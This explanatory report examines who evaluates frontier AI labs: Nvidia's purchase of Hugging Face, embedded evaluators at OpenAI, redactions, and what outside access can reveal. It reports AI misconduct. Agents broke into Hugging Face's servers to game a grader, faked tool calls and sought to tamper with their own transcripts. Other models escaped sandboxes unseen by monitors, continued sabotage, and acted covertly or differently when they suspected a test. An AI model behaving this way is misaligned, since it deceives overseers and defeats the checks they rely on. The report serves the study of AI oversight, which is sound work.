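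Ben Thompson explains Nvidia's motive more broadly in Stratechery's *Hugging Face*, writing that everything the company does "is about avoiding a consolidated world". A chip maker has reason to want many customers, since a few giant labs could bargain down its prices or design their own chips. Nvidia would therefore benefit from findings that weaken the largest labs, especially those that fault their secrecy. Evidence that people can easily strip the guardrails from open models would hurt the campaign.

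Suppose the initiative found that OpenAI's newest model deceives its users. Nvidia supplies OpenAI and owns shares in it, so it would prefer that the finding get little attention. But Nvidia also publishes rival models and campaigns for open weights, which would give it a reason to want the finding widely known. Now suppose the same fault turned up in an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivals leading American models on benchmarks at a much lower cost, which has added to security concerns in Washington. A bad result for Kimi could help OpenAI and win users for Nvidia's own open models. But it would also strengthen the case for restricting open models, which is the risk Nvidia described to its investors.

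These interests don't cancel out, because they would affect different findings or different parts of the same report, and a reader couldn't tell which had prevailed. A report concluding that a lab failed because it worked in secret, and that the remedy is more openness and more testing, would suit Nvidia in nearly all its roles, since more testing needs more computing power. Almost none of those roles would benefit from a conclusion that developers should stop training or releasing some kinds of model, open or closed. So if Nvidia's ownership did distort the initiative's work, it might affect the reports' recommendations more than their rankings of the labs. There is no documented attempt by Nvidia to influence the initiative.

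### Hugging Face's own conflicts

Some conflicts of interest would remain even if Nvidia dropped the deal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, so Hugging Face would be evaluating a company that had harmed it. The break-in gave Hugging Face's staff a grievance against OpenAI, along with unusual knowledge of how its agents behave.

Hugging Face's request to OpenAI for computing power may still be open. If so, Hugging Face might judge OpenAI leniently to get the computing power, or harshly to add pressure. Hugging Face also has approved access to OpenAI's models for security work, which it presumably wants to keep. An honest evaluator could ignore these incentives, but readers couldn't tell whether it had.

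These problems concern OpenAI in particular, so they matter most when the initiative compares OpenAI with other labs. The initiative could address them by having a different organisation run the OpenAI evaluations, or repeat them before the results are published.

The conflict of interest from Hugging Face's own business is harder to remove. The company grows when people share and download open models, so a closed lab's failure is good publicity for the platform. A harsh report on a popular open model would upset a developer whose work brings users to the site. Nvidia's ownership would reinforce this conflict, but Hugging Face would have it under any owner.

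### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia's defenders can point to written commitments. In its filing of 3 September, the company promised to keep Hugging Face an open platform, to let people keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose, and to keep supporting other chip makers. Huang also promised on his own social media account that nobody will need Nvidia's computing power to build on or deploy through Hugging Face. Inside the Suits treats this last promise as personal, although it also appears on Nvidia's blog under his name.

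All four promises concern access to the platform. If Nvidia keeps them, they answer much of The Register's objection, because anyone can check whether a model built for AMD's chips still gets equal treatment. Inside the Suits plans to check the promises when the deal closes and again a year later.

None of them covers the evaluation of labs. Nvidia's blog post lists "model evaluation" among the things that its infrastructure and engineers can help improve. This is an offer to take part in evaluation, though it may mean only faster machines for running benchmarks. A promise of independence would instead limit Nvidia's role. For example, Nvidia could promise not to choose which labs the initiative tests and not to see results before everyone else does. Neither the filing nor the blog post contains such a promise.

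The promises appear in a filing that informs investors of an important event, and the platform's users are not parties to it. When EconoTimes describes Hugging Face as remaining "independent" under the plan, it means that the platform will run without favouring Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia could honour that in full and still decide what the evaluation team works on.

### Huang's resignation and return

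In November 2026 Jensen Huang, who had made the promises, briefly lost the power to keep them. Nvidia's board accepted his resignation as president, chief executive and director on 11 November, with immediate effect, and the company announced it the next day. The analyst Nick Patience noted that four days earlier the board had said Huang would carry on "without interruption". Nvidia gave no reason in its filing. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) attributes the resignation to mounting pressure over his private life. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

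Neither the filing nor the press release mentioned Hugging Face. Begeek's *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia* (2026) reports that Delangue called it a sad day, and describes new doubts about Nvidia's commitment to open-source AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he also reaffirmed his own commitment to open-source AI. He could speak for Hugging Face's intentions, but Nvidia will have the final say after the sale.

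The board unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November, again with immediate effect. NVIDIA said the board was satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. By early December, Delangue was saying that the leadership changes had not derailed the sale.

Huang's absence changed little formally, because the three commitments in the filing belong to the company and any successor would have inherited them. But a successor who had not made them in public could have abandoned them with less harm to their own reputation. The commitments also depended on Huang more than they would have on most chief executives. As Patience pointed out, Nvidia had no board chair until Huang resigned, and Huang set the board's agendas himself. The company has since kept the new chair, Harvey Jones,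 which may make its policies a little less dependent on one man.

A new Nvidia chief executive would probably keep the promises that make the company money, since more people building with open models means more demand for chips. But protecting an evaluation team may cost Nvidia money each time the team publishes bad news about a large customer. If that protection depends only on Huang's goodwill, it could end when he leaves. A written charter for the initiative that Nvidia could not change alone would be safer, though it is not established whether either company has considered one.

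### The founders' record

Hugging Face's founders refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia about a year before the sale, according to 虎嗅网. Delangue has also shown he will confront a frontier lab in public, as when he pressed OpenAI for its agents' traces.

The founders' more recent record is less reassuring. Huang says Delangue approached him about the sale. He also says he would have liked Hugging Face to stay independent, but other bidders were interested, reportedly including Salesforce. If his account is right, staying independent may no longer have been an option, and the founders may have been choosing between buyers.

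Delangue has sided with Nvidia in its recent public campaigns. He signed the open-weights letter, and his company joined the Open Secure AI Alliance. He seems to believe sincerely in open models, which he argued for long before the sale. But his record of agreeing with Nvidia offers little evidence of how he would act if a finding hurt Nvidia. The founders might also leave after the sale, and their record would then be no safeguard.

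### Checking the work, whoever pays for it

A better reply is that critics can check published results no matter who owns the evaluator, so they don't have to rely on anyone's character. Suppose the initiative's grader graded deception more leniently in models from labs in which Nvidia has invested. Anyone who compared the transcripts with the grades could find the pattern, and Nvidia could do little about it.

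That protects the results of a test once the initiative has decided to run and publish it, but not the choice of test. An evaluator could have twenty good alignment tests, with closed models doing worse on ten and open models doing worse on the other ten. If it runs only the first ten and publishes all its code and transcripts, every result will be correct and reproducible. Yet readers will conclude that closed models are less aligned, and they will find nothing wrong in the published files.

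An owner could influence other choices in the same way, such as which labs to examine, how large a token budget to allow, or when to publish. The same report on the dangers of closed models would have more effect in the week before a vote on restricting open ones than a month later.

Outsiders can sometimes fill the gaps by running the missing tests, provided the tests need only outside access and someone else has the money and interest to run them. This doesn't work when the initiative has seen a lab's internal logs or unpublished weights under a private agreement, because critics can't examine the same material.

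The initiative could make selective testing easier to detect by announcing in advance which labs and models it plans to examine, which tests it will run and when it will publish the results. It would then have to explain any omissions. Medical researchers register their trials for much the same reason. The initiative could also include Nvidia's own models, under the same tests and publication rules as other companies' models.

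## The case for evaluators who work inside the labs

An outside evaluator that announces its tests in advance is easier to trust, but it still sees only what a lab shows its customers. Several organisations that specialise in AI testing think this limited access is the bigger problem. They want labs to let in embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the lab under contract.

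Apollo Research studies scheming, which is when a model covertly works against its developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it objects that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It points out that the July break-in arose much earlier in development, so a check just before launch could not have caught it.

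A model can also do serious harm inside a lab long before customers get it, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the lab's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. An outside evaluator could not have discovered the gap in OpenAI's monitoring in July by sending questions to ChatGPT. Apollo Research adds that a model may recognise that it could be in a test and behave differently than it normally would, a problem known as evaluation awareness. An evaluator inside the lab could look at records of the model's ordinary work instead.

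These are good reasons for inside access, but they don't establish that evaluators need to work on site, since a lab could send them its logs. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) reply in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a lab can protect sensitive material better on its own premises, and that evaluators there can ask the relevant staff about surprising results. They concede that on-site evaluators will come across trade secrets and take up employees' time.

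They also cite nuclear power, banking and meat production, where on-site inspection is common. The comparison makes the AI version look a little stronger than it is, because nuclear plants must by law admit government inspectors, whereas AI labs have so far let evaluators in voluntarily.

METR carried out the first trial in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second trial was METR's investigation of the July break-in, which included six days at OpenAI's offices with Redwood Research. One person finding several vulnerabilities in three weeks is decent evidence that embedding evaluators is worthwhile, though neither visit lasted long enough to test a permanent arrangement.

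### The September pledges

In September, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, he considers them key to verifying that labs follow the safety practices they announce. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI on 12 September. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman offered evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft generally supported the idea.

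Anthropic was the first to name an evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that pooled or government sources should fund such work, neither of which exists yet.

That choice seems at odds with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September that more than 100 people signed. The forum, a network of organisations that test AI, asked labs to use evaluators that no frontier lab owns or governs, that do no other significant business with frontier labs, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Hugging Face might also fail it under Nvidia's ownership, if Nvidia's chip sales to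 the labs count. However, the letter is about embedded evaluators, and the Open Alignment Initiative may not want to embed anyone.

### What OpenAI wants assessors to test

On 22 September, OpenAI published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. It sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

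A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model's safety that evidence can test, such as "This model does not switch off its own monitoring during internal use." The claim should come with its conditions, assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it has to state what risk remains.

One of the four areas is the safety cases, which OpenAI expects several assessors to divide up by expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff kept to the conditions they had set themselves. They would also look for training methods that reward deception or getting round restrictions. Another area is the safeguards around a model, which assessors would attack with partial inside knowledge, or "grey box access". They would try to prompt the model into ignoring its restrictions,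 and check whether the safeguards still stop it from giving dangerous help with hacking or biology. OpenAI also wants realistic tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, which were among the defences that failed in July.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a lab's safety claims. This gives them something definite to check. But the lab writes the claims, so evaluators could fail to examine a danger the lab didn't think to include. OpenAI says it wants assessors to find risks it has missed, which would require letting them look beyond the claims.

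OpenAI's document also gives labs time to fix problems before publication and lets them request redactions. It was vaguer about access than Altman had been ten days earlier. OpenAI named no partners, set no access terms, and said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work. Apollo Research warned the following week that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over real decisions.

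### The November agreements

OpenAI named its partners on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls and whether tests can provoke such behaviour. They will also look for it in OpenAI's internal use of its models and examine whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The project will produce two public reports.

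METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run.

Goodfire, which also works with Hugging Face on the safety of open models, will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models. It will do this mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders can't rely on it as an audit. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four evaluators, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

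### Six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, was due to start a pilot in early December 2026 in which its staff would spend six weeks in OpenAI's offices. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms.

Their main job is to assess OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which are supposed to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). Suppose OpenAI finds in a test that a model deceives users in 1% of conversations. The rate might be low only because the test was easy to pass, so Transluce could check whether the test included the situations where deception is most likely and whether the grader detected deception when it happened.

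The staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and run some of their own tests. They may also see selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

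If OpenAI selects which evaluations Transluce sees, a favourable report will be evidence about only those evaluations. The promise to publish refusals helps only when Transluce knows enough to make a request.

OpenAI also has to approve each member of the team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if these redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The two sides take disagreements to OpenAI's point of contact, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly, and will give it the unredacted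 findings.

The one outright ban prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Yet the risks from such models are a large part of the argument for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that an unreleased research model, like the one involved in July, was routinely deceiving its testers, it could tell the committee but not the public.

### Transluce's money and rules

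OpenAI is not paying Transluce or its staff for the pilot, though it will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November, allows paid evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, but Transluce had done none by then. It refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and it holds no shares in AI developers.

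The policy also commits Transluce to publishing how much of its revenue comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025 Transluce received nothing from the companies, but 32% of its revenue came from personal donations by employees of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. The gifts were unrestricted, and the donors have no right to influence the report. Still, a reader who worries about Nvidia's interests has reason to worry a little about the Anthropic donors, who might prefer to see OpenAI do badly.

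Under the policy, Transluce must disclose such funding alongside its results. It must also bar people from evaluating a developer they work for, or one in which they, their spouse or their dependants have a significant financial interest. The policy's examples of AI developers include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but not the chip maker Nvidia, so it is unclear whether Transluce would have to disclose a donation from Nvidia in the same way.

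Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs (Transluce, *Governance*). In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds several loopholes in AEF-1. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs at a lab, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a lab's competitor owns it, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it.

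His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes how members of the forum share staff and donors with one another and with the industry. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. These ties make the evaluators less separate from the labs than the word "outside" suggests. They are not evidence that anyone has softened a finding, and people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have often worked near a lab.

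### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Critics compared the November agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx considers these conversations important because "they tell you what you're missing". None of the four can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work.

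Even those conversations come with conditions. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently, though it may say publicly that OpenAI refused an attestation. These conditions would discourage an employee who wanted to warn the evaluators quietly.

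Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI has voluntarily brought in credible evaluators, but he concludes that it has not kept Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the US government in September. It did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and Mowshowitz reads the omission as a sign of retreat. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

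OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can use a process to get OpenAI to confirm things they learn informally. Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

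Her description may be accurate, since outside evaluators don't usually get access to unreleased models and raw reasoning. But the lack of an industry standard is a weak excuse for not meeting the one Altman set himself. Transluce, which has good reason to be polite about its host, writes that its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. It won't be clear until 2027 whether the pilot leads to fuller access.

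### Anthropic's redactions

OpenAI is not the only lab to limit what the public learns from an outside assessment. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that they were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. NPR reports that the finding raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

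Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how a lab doubled its pace might well help competitors do the same, and people who worry about fast progress have cause to want it kept private. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers of the redacted report can't tell which motive Anthropic had.

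The redactions left METR's conclusion intact, though it was uncomfortable for Anthropic, but removed the information another team would need to check it. Delangue's case for open evaluation depends on letting other people repeat the work, and here they have to trust METR.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the July break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October and reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

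OpenAI said the safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies. It did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that on 9 October OpenAI called the conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

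Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing. Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers' open letter of 8 October, says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors. He says that he coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

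Wang's case seems different. She says OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. She says that she had asked the IT department to remove the access, but it failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information for an article about how difficult it is to monitor OpenAI's Astra model.

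The two sides may contradict each other less than they appear to. If the rules were changing during the investigation, Korbak could have broken one while sincerely believing he was doing his job. OpenAI could also have had good grounds that it can't publish without exposing more confidential information. Outsiders cannot settle who is right without the evidence.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so the first fear has not come true. Their concern that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak is harder to check. If they are afraid, every embedded evaluation at OpenAI would be weaker, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, whatever the contract allows.

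### Depending on the lab for access

No chip maker owns these evaluators, so they avoid the conflict of interest that Nvidia would bring to Hugging Face. But they can do this work only as long as a lab lets them in. Transluce's pilot should end around mid-January. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access, but has not settled the details with OpenAI. It may therefore be writing a report about OpenAI before it knows how much access OpenAI will give it next time.

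Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this kind of pressure. A ban on payment for favourable findings doesn't help either, since the reward would be the next invitation. Even without a threat from OpenAI, an evaluator could guess that a harsh report would make the next negotiation harder, and choose gentler wording.

A lab that expelled a critical evaluator would attract attention, particularly if several others were still working there and could say what had happened. The AI Evaluator Forum asks labs to embed more than one organisation and to let them report where their conclusions differ, which would make it harder for one cautious team to determine how critical the reporting is. But a lab could instead narrow an evaluator's contract slightly the next year and cite security as the reason, which would be much less conspicuous.

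If the Open Alignment Initiative relies on the access any customer has, it won't need an invitation from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it will have to evaluate the labs without the unreleased models, raw reasoning and internal transcripts that Transluce's staff expect to see.

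## How much can be learned without inside access

Outside evaluators can show that a model misbehaves far more easily than they can show that it doesn't. One transcript of a model deceiving a user proves that it sometimes deceives users, even if the evaluator knows little about the lab. But evaluators can't tell from honest transcripts, even a thousand of them, how the model behaves in situations they haven't tested. Inside access is useful mostly because it helps them learn about that untested behavior.

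### Levels of access

Researchers usually sort access by how much of the model an evaluator can reach. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gave to possible next words. White-box access adds the rest, including activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further.

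Other researchers use the same labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, uses grey-box access to mean system logs and records of agents' actions, without any of the model's internals. When OpenAI offered assessors "grey box access" in September, it meant partial inside knowledge of its safeguards. Assessors therefore know little about what a lab means by grey-box access until it lists what is included.

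An evaluator can also have deep access of one kind and none of another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts source code, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because an evaluator can be given them with or without access to the model. In October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They had only the risk report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but could not test the model.

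Put together, the main levels and the alignment questions they help to answer look roughly like this:

| Access | What the evaluator can examine | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer queries | Inputs and outputs of the released product | Does the model misbehave in these situations, and how often? |
| Raw reasoning and versions without safeguards | The model's full written reasoning, and its behaviour with filters off | Did the model suspect a test? Did it deceive on purpose? |
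| Weights | Activations, and the effects of fine-tuning or altering the model | Does the model recognise tests without writing so? Does it behave worse when it doesn't? |
| Training checkpoints | Copies of the model from different stages of training | When did a bad tendency appear, and did training strengthen it? |
| Internal logs | Transcripts from training, testing and staff use | What have the lab's agents already done? |
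| Documents and staff | Safety cases, internal results, explanations | Does the lab follow its own rules? What has it failed to test? |

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on the model while the weights stay with the lab. Secure enclaves like the one in Google's double-blind evaluation might eventually make this practical.

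What evaluators can learn also depends on how much time they have. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A customer can spend months on a released model, but query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics, and the product's guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do.

### What a clean result rules out

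Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials and the model never misbehaves. If the true rate of bad behaviour is p, the chance of seeing n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is about 0.1%.

A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 bad episodes in a million uses. The bound also assumes the trials are independent, but 3,000 rewordings of one prompt may provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate trials.

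A clean result also applies only to situations like those in the test. In one set of evaluations, UK AISI found no case in which a model sabotaged safety research unprompted. But when the institute tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt that was already under way, Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

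The same arithmetic applies to a lab's own staff, but they can search the records of everything their models have done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. While assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a batch it had missed, which contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

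No outsider could have run those searches as a customer. But the fourth case was discovered because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to someone else, which is a decent argument for giving outside evaluators inside access rather than leaving the job entirely to the lab.

### When the model recognises the test

The arithmetic assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, could make that assumption false. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2 December 2026) covers the British institute's tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

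A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and a model that does conclude this may behave no differently. But suppose, as a worst case, that a model recognises 96% of 3,000 trials as tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do otherwise. Only the other 120 trials provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to 3/120, or 2.5%, and the evaluator would need 75,000 clean trials to bring it back to 0.1%.

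This is an illustration, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. The result depends heavily on how much recognition changes behaviour. If recognition only halved the rate of bad behaviour, the 3,000 clean trials would count as 1,560, and the bound would be about 0.2%.

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the effect in o3, an older OpenAI model, by editing its written reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that o3 took covert actions in 13.2% of cases normally and 24.2% when the researchers removed passages in which it speculated about being in a test. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The tests therefore understated o3's tendency to act covertly, but they were still useful, and the milder assumption fits o3 much better than the worst case does. An ordinary customer could not have run this experiment, because it required editing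 the model's reasoning partway through.

The effect on newer models is less clear. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% for its earlier model Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) fairly objects that the company said little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. Anthropic has full access to its own models, so readers lack this information because of what the company measured or chose to publish.

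Outsiders could not have produced the 43% figure either, since it came from inspecting the model's internals. Reading its written reasoning would not have been enough. Apollo Research notes that in Mythos Preview, Anthropic found test awareness in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time and unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to suppress the internal signals of test awareness and see whether the model then behaves worse. It would use that access itself, so it is not neutral, but the gap between the two figures supports its case.

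Evaluators may also learn less from written reasoning as models become able to do more of their thinking without writing it down. The British institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most, 凤凰网科技 reports.

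Actions alone are also harder to interpret. In a simulated sandbox with weak protection, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

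Inside access doesn't always let evaluators determine how well a model is aligned. When Apollo Research received early checkpoints of Opus 4.6, it saw so much test awareness that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Evaluators with unusual access can also disagree about why a model did well. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

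### The July break-in from both sides

Besides OpenAI's own inquiry, there were two investigations of the break-in at Hugging Face, with very different levels of access. Hugging Face had only the traces the agents left on its servers, and it could not tell from them which model was responsible or what the agents were trying to do.

METR and Redwood Research had inside access at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits to the company. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits, mostly to have AI agents read this material.

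The transcripts showed why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit was not exploitable. They already had a way to get the hidden answers, so their main aim was to learn how the grader worked and make a false solution look genuine. An outsider who saw only the attack could easily have concluded that they were after the answers.

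The agents were also more organised than the attack alone would suggest. While it was active, one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to learn something useful to the rest.

At least 20% of the agents in the sample expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated grader rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out having missed better fakes. An evaluator who gets hold of a lab's internal logs still has to ask whether the agents altered them.

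The investigation had large gaps too. OpenAI chose the dates it covered. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. They had agreed not to examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase other passages.

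The question about training is probably the most important for preventing another incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Investigators can't answer the training question from transcripts of the incident alone, because someone has to look at the model during training.

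### A tendency that grew during training

Apollo Research and OpenAI did this for a different question in July 2026. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn the goal of doing what users and developers want, or the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

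*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed. The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where finishing a coding task required breaking a promise to a supervisor.

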